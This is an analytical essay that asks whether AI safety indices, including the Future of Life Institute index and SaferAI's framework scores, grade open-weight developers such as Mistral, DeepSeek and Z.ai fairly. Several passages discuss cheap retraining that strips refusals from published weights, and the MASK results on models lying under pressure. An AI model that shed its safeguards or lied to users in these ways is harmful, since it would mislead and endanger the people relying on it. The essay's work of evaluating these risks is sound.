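Current harms is the only domain in which Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta. The experts marked Meta down for chatbots that acted as sexual companions and for harm to children, including a case in which a jury's finding cost it $375 million. These were failures of products that Meta runs itself. Mistral and DeepSeek did poorly on safety benchmarks. xAI received a failing grade after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

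Signing the Code is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. This indicator records whether a company signed, not whether it keeps its promises. Meta refused to sign but has a higher grade than Mistral, which did sign, so other indicators outweighed this one. The experts described Mistral as the company most dismissive of risks from advanced AI.

### Where published weights count against a company

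The index deals with open weights most directly in "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", one of nine indicators under current harms. This indicator distinguishes fine-tuning on a company's own platform, where the company's filters stay on, from the release of full weights, which lets users disable every protection unless the developer has built in tamper-resistant controls.

Staff recorded on the sheet that the flagship weights of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were protected. They recorded that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had fully released their weights and had no tamper-resistant safeguards.

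A publisher could in principle do well on this indicator by making its safeguards hard to remove, but none of the defences that Hossain and colleagues tested in TamperBench withstood every attack while keeping the model useful. The indicator is therefore close to hosting-dependent. It is still fair, because the Code also names fine-tuning attacks.

The evidence behind the three entries is thin. The links for DeepSeek and Z.ai lead to the pages of older models, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6, and the link for Mistral leads to a Google search for "mistral large 3". None leads to a test of tampering. The entries are probably correct, but an expert using the sheet would have had to take them on trust.

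Publishing weights also earns credit on one indicator, user privacy, which is based on whether people can run a company's best model on their own machines, where nobody else sees their prompts. DeepSeek and Z.ai get a yes. Meta apparently does too, although the fine-tuning sheet lists the same model's weights as protected. Mistral seems to have no entry in the privacy row. Meta's yes and Mistral's missing entry may be left over from the previous edition, when Meta's flagship was an open-weight Llama model and the index didn't cover Mistral.

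The sheet marks DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba "yes" on watermarking because a Chinese standard requires companies to label AI-generated content. A company can add these labels to the output of its own service, but someone who runs DeepSeek V4 at home can leave them out. The "yes" therefore applies to the hosted version and is little evidence about the downloaded one.

The institute gave the experts several pages on how Chinese law shapes what companies there publish, so that they wouldn't judge those companies by American and European practices. Its account of the method contains no comparable guidance on open weights. The experts had to decide for themselves whether a developer that releases its weights deserved a lower grade for lacking a control, a higher standard for having given it up, or neither.

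The index's stated limitations don't mention release either. The Future of Life Institute warns that it relies mainly on public information, can't verify companies' claims and struggles to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. It also treats benchmark results as a floor, because they leave out many real harms. The warning about transparency matters most for Mistral, which published no framework and didn't answer the survey. If Mistral had sent the AI Office a thorough Framework in confidence, the experts would not have known.

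### The missing words in Measure 5.1

Future of Life Institute staff also compared the Code's measures with eight companies' frameworks in *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security*, a grading sheet from the Winter 2025 edition. The sheet does not cover Mistral.

The sheet's version of Measure 5.1 calls for safety mitigations that are "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle" and keep systemic risks acceptable. That is close to Commitment 5, the general promise that stands above the measure. Two parts of the measure itself are missing:

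- the requirement that mitigations be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, with fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as the named examples;
- the instruction to take the model's release and distribution strategy into account.

The Summer 2026 sheet repeats the shortened version word for word. It adds summaries of laws from California, New York and Illinois but doesn't restore the missing parts.

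Leaving fine-tuning attacks out of the shortened text of Measure 5.1 favours developers who publish weights. An expert given the full text could have seen that a model has a problem under the measure if cheap retraining removes its refusals. The shortened text requires only "appropriate" mitigations, and refusal training can look appropriate to someone who isn't thinking about retraining.

Leaving out release strategy probably favours publishers too. The stricter reading of those words fits the rest of the chapter better, and on that reading the omission hides a requirement on publishers. The omission hurts them only on the looser reading, because it removes their best justification for not having a prompt filter.

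Meta is an exception. The 2026 sheet summarises Meta's promise that its mitigations will withstand realistic attacks for the planned form of release, including further training of open weights. This promise closely matches both parts of Measure 5.1 that the shortened version leaves out. An expert comparing Meta's column with the shortened version couldn't have seen the match, and so might have given Meta too little credit.

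The sheets' summary of Commitment 6, on security, leaves out two exemptions that help developers who publish their weights. It describes a duty to protect models along the entire lifecycle, but doesn't say that the duty ends when the weights become public or that it doesn't apply to a model weaker than one anyone can download. The summary of Measure 6.2 does refer to "unreleased" weights, so a careful reader could have guessed the first exemption but not the second.

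Neither sheet quotes the Code in its row on continuous monitoring. That row should have quoted Measure 3.5, which is one of the duties publishers find hardest to meet.

These gaps probably changed few grades. The institute told the experts to use the legal texts as background, not as a rubric, and some experts may know the Code well. Fine-tuning also has its own indicator elsewhere in the index. The Winter 2025 sheet had no framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba for the experts to compare with the legal texts. The omissions matter more to readers who treat the sheet as a summary of the Code's requirements, though they can check it against the full chapter, which the institute reproduces elsewhere.

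### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, examined a narrower body of evidence in more detail. Its study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, revised March 2026), scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria.

They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and describe them as an aspirational benchmark. The criteria fall into four dimensions of equal weight:

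- risk identification, which includes working out how a model could cause harm;
- risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting the most risk a company will accept;
- risk treatment, meaning safeguards and the monitoring of whether they work;
- risk governance, meaning who decides, who checks and what the company discloses.

For each criterion, a company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Firm promises earn more than statements that a company "may consider" something. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the results. The team published a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes, which the AI Safety Index doesn't allow.

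Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Meta came fourth with 21%. The last column of the table combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion.

| Dimension | Meta | xAI | Median of 12 | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 5% | 21% | 54% |
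| Risk governance | 15% | 16% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 21% | 16% | 18% | 51% |

Meta did best on risk modelling. Its 41% was the highest of any company, because its framework describes concrete threat scenarios and the capabilities that would make them possible. Its lowest score was for governance, which covers matters such as internal audit and board oversight.

These scores are for Meta's earlier Frontier AI Framework, because Stelling and colleagues' assessment period closed before Meta replaced it in April 2026. Parts of the new version would face the same deductions. For example, Meta now promises to report critical incidents "as appropriate", a phrase that Stelling and colleagues single out as leaving a company free to do little.

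The study has no scores for the other four companies. Mistral and Z.ai (listed under its former name, Zhipu AI) had promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish frameworks but hadn't done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise there. A missing score shouldn't be read as a zero, but it makes these companies look no worse than one that was never considered for assessment. By contrast, Meta published a framework and received a public score of 21%.

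### Criteria that presume hosting

Most of the SaferAI study's criteria that depend on the developer hosting the model probably fall under risk treatment. This category covers containment (preventing the model from being stolen or escaping) and deployment measures. The study's examples of deployment measures are fine-tuning, input and output filters, and monitoring of use. Of these, only fine-tuning the model to behave safely carries over to downloaded copies, and retraining can undo it.

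A company that publishes weights can still score on these criteria, because the researchers grade what its framework promises. If Meta promises to filter and monitor its own chatbot, it earns marks even though those measures don't affect copies on other people's computers. Stelling and colleagues note that Meta's commitments on monitoring after deployment were more detailed than Google DeepMind's, although Google's flagship model is hosted. A company that offers both hosted and open-weight models can therefore score too well on criteria that depend on hosting, while one that publishes only weights loses marks.

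The scores also depend on what a company documents. The researchers warn that they check whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company could earn marks for defining capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. A company that does careful work but never documents it could score badly.

The choice of evidence can change how companies rank. The SaferAI study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and model documentation, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index also puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

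The two main analyses also overlap. For its safety-frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on its evidence, though the institute's own experts did the grading. If both analyses find the same weakness in Meta's framework, those findings are therefore not fully independent. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third in SaferAI's assessment with 24%. SaferAI disclosed this, but the score still warrants some caution.

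### A mapping that gives no grades

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), a report hosted by the University of Oxford, follows the Code's structure most closely. It lists company practices alongside the measures in the third draft and states that it does not assess whether any company complies.

This makes it useful for judging whether a measure is realistic. If several companies already promise something similar, a signatory can hardly argue that it is impossible. For a publisher of weights, it matters which companies those are. If five developers log prompts to models they host, that shows logging is feasible for hosts, but not for a developer whose users run the model on their own hardware.

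The draft is also out of date, since the drafters changed its numbering and substance before publishing the final chapter. Anyone using the mapping today has to check each measure against the final text.

### Grading against the Code and grading on similar criteria

Stelling and colleagues write that their criteria are similar to some of the Code's provisions, but they leave properly aligning the criteria with the Code to future work. Two invented companies show how similar criteria can still produce different verdicts.

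The first company has signed the Code and publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model. It sends the AI Office a detailed Framework, with measurable tiers and tests on retrained copies of the model, and posts a two-page summary on its website. The AI Office might well be satisfied, but the AI Safety Index's graders would see only the summary and whatever the company chose to add in the survey. SaferAI's researchers would find most of their 65 criteria missing from the two pages.

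The second company publishes a 60-page document with named risk owners, an audit committee and a capability threshold for each danger, but it sets the thresholds so high that no model it plans to build could reach them. The document would score well under SaferAI's method. Under Measure 4.1, the company would have to justify to the AI Office why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and it would probably fail.

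Properly grading a developer against the Code would require the final wording (including the exemptions for published weights), the full Framework and Model Report, and a reliable answer on whether the model falls in the systemic-risk class. Only the AI Office can demand all of that. DeepSeek's F in the index therefore can't show that it has breached the AI Act, whose systemic-risk duties may not apply to its models. Nobody has yet publicly assessed Muse Spark Open against Article 55, so Meta's better grades can't show compliance either.

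## Whether low grades show weak safety or unsuitable criteria

Mistral received an F and came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. In July 2026 it argued that the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. If that is right, the grade is weak evidence of how carefully the company works.

### Mistral's objection

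Mistral said that with open-weight models, "enterprises decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed" and can build in the controls they need. A bank and a hospital need different filters, and each probably knows its users better than the developer does. Graders who assess only the developer's safeguards will record a missing filter even if every large customer runs a good one.

Mistral also objected to a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else", and presented open models as a check on that power. The index offers some support for this, as its staff found no independent review of safety evaluations at any of the nine companies. Several developers of hosted models let outside organisations run tests before release, but outsiders cannot download the models to repeat those tests.

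### The case for counting every missing control

The opposing view is that a safety grade should fall if publishing a model's weights removes a control and nothing replaces it, because the risk rises whatever the developer's reasons. A cyberattack does a hospital the same harm even if the developer had a good reason for not blocking the attacker.

CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a policy submission from a Brussels think tank, supports much of this view. It raises the same concerns about recall and stripped safeguards but does not recommend that developers keep all weights private. It proposes standards under which "openness is granted in proportion to demonstrated safety", with few restrictions on less capable models and stronger evidence required for advanced ones.

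CFG also gives a reason to doubt that customers will supply the missing controls. Leading hosted developers offer safety tools and compliance support with their models, while open-weight models come with neither by default. Most European organisations would have to build their own, using engineers who are hard to find, or combine products from several suppliers. Some will accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, and standard tests may not detect the change.

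Mistral's argument also leaves out attackers, who have no wish to add a filter.

### Sorting the criteria

Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much of a grade comes from controls that publishers can't have. Criteria fall into three groups.

| Group | Examples | What a publisher of weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Release-neutral | Governance, risk thresholds, evaluation before release | As much as a host can |
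| Adaptable | Monitoring after release, incident channels | Part of the work, often by other methods |
| Hosting-dependent | Live filters, account bans | Only on a version it hosts itself |

A simple test is to compare the grades with and without the criteria that depend on hosting the model. If the gap between an open-weight developer and one that hosts its model almost disappears without those criteria, they explain the low grade. If most of the gap remains, the open-weight developer is also behind on work it could do without controlling the running model.

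Suppose an index has ten criteria of equal weight, each scored from 0 to 100.

| | Number of criteria | Open-weight developer | Hosted peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release-neutral | 4 | 40 each | 60 each |
| Adaptable | 3 | 20 each | 60 each |
| Hosting-dependent | 3 | 0 each | 60 each |
| Average of all ten | 10 | 22 | 60 |
| Average without hosting-dependent criteria | 7 | 31.4 | 60 |

The gap falls from 38 points to 28.6, so three quarters of it remains. The gap is still 20 points on the four release-neutral criteria alone, and publishing the weights can't justify any of that.

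The developer could fairly object that the three hosting-dependent criteria account for 18 points of the original 38-point gap (three differences of 60, divided by ten). Removing them narrows the gap by only 9.4 points because each of the other seven then counts for more. Anyone who quotes one of these figures should explain how it was calculated.

### Why dropping criteria can hide risk

Rescoring helps to explain a grade, but it would be a bad way to set one because it could reward a developer for giving up safety controls. Suppose a hosted developer matches the open-weight developer's scores on the first seven criteria but has poor filters, so it scores 10 on each of the last three, which depend on hosting. Its average is 25. If it gives up its remaining controls by publishing its weights, and the graders drop the last three criteria, its average rises to 31.4.

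Dropping the criteria also treats careful and careless publishers alike. One publisher might filter dangerous material out of its training data and test a retrained copy of its model, while another does neither. If they match on the other seven criteria, both receive 31.4.

A better method is to grade how well a developer achieves the purpose of each control, and to give credit for substitutes. For example, graders could assess how well a developer prevents its model from helping someone make a weapon, given how it releases the model, rather than check whether it filters prompts. A developer that hosts its model might meet this criterion with a filter, while one that publishes the weights might meet it by showing that even a retrained copy gives no serious help.

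Casper and colleagues provide a useful list of possible substitutes:

- curating the training data;
- training the model to resist tampering;
- testing what happens when someone tampers with it;
- releasing it in stages;
- tracing modified copies and their use.

The credit should depend on evidence that the substitute works. If the open-weight developer in the example averaged 30 on the last three criteria by using substitutes, its overall score would be 31, almost the same as if graders had dropped those criteria. But a developer with no substitutes would stay at 22. A developer that showed its model had too little dangerous capability to need a filter might get the full 60 on each of the three, for an overall score of 40.

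Publishers would often get lower grades than well-defended hosts, because cheap retraining can remove most safeguards in published weights. Graders would also have to compare very different measures, which takes more judgement than checking for a filter. This approach is still better than giving every publisher zero or ignoring the risk.

### Mistral's grade without the disputed criteria

Outsiders can't run the exact test on the Future of Life Institute's index without scores for individual indicators, but the definitions of its 37 indicators show roughly how many depend on hosting.

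| Group | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Release-neutral | 29 | Dangerous-capability evaluations, company structure, whistleblowing policy |
| Adaptable | 6 | Bug bounties, watermarking, incident reporting, risk treatment |
| Mostly hosting-dependent | 1 | Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning |
| Favours open weights | 1 | User privacy |

Some of these placements are debatable. Risk treatment, for example, includes filters and monitoring of use as well as measures that a publisher of open weights can take. But even if two or three indicators changed groups, most of the index would still apply regardless of how a model is released.

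The fine-tuning indicator is in the current-harms domain, so removing that whole domain gives a rough version of the test. Each company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, and the letter grade for current harms gives a range for the score to remove. An F, for example, means a score from 0 to just under 0.7.

Mistral's overall score of 0.33 implies a total of 1.98 across the six domains. Its score for current harms is between 0 and 0.7, so its average across the other five domains is between 0.26 and 0.40. The same calculation works for the other companies.

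| Company | Flagship model | Published score | Score without current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Hosted | 1.32 | 1.38 to 1.44 |
| Z.ai | Open-weight | 0.88 | 0.66 to 0.72 |
| Alibaba | Hosted | 0.87 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| xAI | Hosted | 0.65 | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 0.47 | 0.36 to 0.42 |
| Mistral | Open-weight | 0.33 | 0.26 to 0.40 |

Mistral would still fail by a wide margin, because a D- starts at 0.7. Z.ai and DeepSeek would lose points, because they scored higher in current harms than their average across the other domains. If the safety-frameworks domain were also removed, to allow for the filters in risk treatment, Mistral could reach at most about 0.5.

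Mistral's F in governance is even harder to blame on open weights, because none of the four indicators depends on who can download a model. They cover the company's structure and mandate, how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and whether staff can safely raise concerns.

Some experts found little to evaluate at Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and others noted no reports of retaliation there, so Mistral's F isn't evidence that it mistreats its staff. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Mistral could publish one without changing how it releases models.

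The SaferAI study allows a similar check on Meta. Excluding risk treatment, the dimension in which Stelling and colleagues count filters and monitoring of use, raises Meta's score only from about 21% to about 22%. xAI's score rises from 16% to about 20%, because its 5% for risk treatment was by far its lowest score. Hosting a model does little to raise a company's score if the company commits to few controls in its framework.

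The most common weaknesses in that study don't depend on hosting either. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that publishes its weights could score higher on these criteria than most competitors that host their models, even if it logged no prompts.

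### Large differences among open-weight developers

The three companies with open-weight flagships have quite different results, which suggests that publishing weights is not the main factor in the grade. Z.ai's overall score is more than two and a half times Mistral's, and it is higher than xAI's, even though xAI's flagship is hosted. The companies' safety benchmark results also differ.

| Measure | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Mistral | xAI (hosted) |
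|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall index score | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| AIR-Bench, requests properly refused | 94% | 78% | 40% | 77% |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| MASK, lying under pressure (lower is better) | 15.8 | 32.6 | 58.6 | 48.3 |

Z.ai's result on AIR-Bench, a test built on government rules and company policies, was slightly better than OpenAI's 93%. Publishing weights evidently doesn't stop a developer from training a model to refuse harmful requests. Z.ai's result and Mistral's 40% both apply to the models before anyone tampers with them.

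Mistral could argue that it trains its models to refuse less because it lets customers set their own limits. That is a reasonable defence of a low refusal rate in a business product, but it works less well for MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A company can't easily filter out lies that look like ordinary answers. Google's hosted Gemini scored 53.8 on MASK, almost as bad as Mistral, so this weakness isn't limited to open-weight models.

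Mistral's HELM Safety score of 0.67 may not be directly comparable with Google's. It is an average of five tests, including a score of 0.14 on a test of social discrimination. Gemini scored 0.00 on the same test, but its published average of 0.87 matches the mean of its other four scores. Leaving out that test would raise Mistral's average to about 0.8. The index may therefore have made Mistral look worse than Google partly because of inconsistent averaging, which is unrelated to how either company releases its models.

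xAI's F shows that a company can control a running model and still fail. In January 2026, after the reports of sexual images made with Grok, xAI announced new limits on editing pictures of real people on X, but investigations found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app. xAI could have blocked this on its own servers. A publisher of weights couldn't have done the same for private copies, so xAI's failure doesn't show that the two kinds of release are equally safe.

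### Unanswered surveys and other confounds

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey all ranked above the four that didn't. The table gives average overall scores by type of flagship model and by whether the company answered.

| Flagship model | Answered the survey | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 2.07 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta) | 0.76 (Alibaba, xAI) |
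| Open-weight | 0.88 (Z.ai) | 0.40 (DeepSeek, Mistral) |

Companies that answered got higher grades than those that did not, both among open-weight developers and among the others. Open-weight developers got lower grades than the others whether or not they answered, although Z.ai was the only one that did. Their lower grades could mean that Mistral's objection is right or that their safety work is weaker, and nine companies are too few to separate the two explanations.

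Not answering the survey probably lowers a company's grade directly. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing, where companies publish little, and Meta and Google DeepMind gave details of their policies in their answers. xAI had answered in earlier editions but not in this one, and its grade fell from D to F. However, companies with strong safety programmes also have more reason to answer, so failure to answer can't explain the whole difference in grades. Z.ai answered and still got an F in governance.

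The evidence sheets also contain errors. The entry on Alibaba's incident response lists emergency drills and a 24-hour duty roster and cites the company survey, but Alibaba didn't answer that survey. The text may be about another company. If experts relied on it, Alibaba's grade for current harms may be too high.

Missing frameworks also make low grades harder to interpret, since Mistral may have sent the AI Office a Framework that the experts never saw. Mistral's F shows that customers can't check its safety process, but not whether that process is weak.

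Some of the criteria also reflect a particular view of AI risk. Axios noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several members of its panel share those concerns. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the overall score, and one of the information-sharing indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence for now. Mistral, whose leaders play down such risks, could reasonably dispute these criteria. The dispute would be about which risks matter rather than about open weights, since a company that kept its weights closed but held the same views would lose the same marks.

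Capability also matters, because a less capable model may need fewer safeguards. CFG puts Mistral's models six to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones, but the experts graded every company against the same absolute standards. The index must include at least one company from each of three continents, so Mistral may have been compared with stronger developers partly because it is European. However, Mistral could rely on this argument only if it published tests showing that its model is too weak to be dangerous, and the grading sheets list no such tests for Mistral Large 3.

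### Whether openness deserves credit

The index gives publishers some credit for letting people run a model privately. Its indicator on support for outside safety research also counts access to models, so an expert could have given credit for published weights. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral still got an F in existential safety, the domain that contains this indicator.

An index that counts only the risks of publishing a model's weights would leave out the benefit to safety research. Casper and colleagues report that DeepSeek's release of R1 allowed independent researchers to study a model close to the frontier. CFG worries about misuse but agrees that open weights let outsiders audit and stress-test a model directly.

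But a developer can publish weights and then ignore what researchers find. Casper and colleagues argue that a serious science of open-weight safety also needs openness about research, methods and evaluations. Graders could give credit to a developer that publishes its tests so others can repeat them, protects good-faith researchers from legal threats, and fixes the problems they find in its next model. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral would then receive different amounts of credit, depending on what each had done.

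This credit shouldn't replace testing before release. By the time researchers can study published weights, attackers can download them too. Giving outside evaluators access before release deserves more credit because their findings can still stop or delay publication.

Mistral's argument about concentrated power is harder to fit into a safety grade. Releasing a model's weights may well help prevent a few companies from gaining too much control over AI, but it can also help an attacker. Averaging the two effects could obscure a serious weapons risk because of a political benefit. An index could report the effect on concentration of power separately and let readers decide how much it matters.

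Public buyers may soon have to make that choice. CFG wants EU governments to use their purchasing power to support European open-weight developers, including Mistral. It also suggests that governments favour products with demonstrated safety evaluations over equally capable ones with no published assessments. Under that rule, Mistral could lose a contract to another open-weight developer only because that developer had published its tests.
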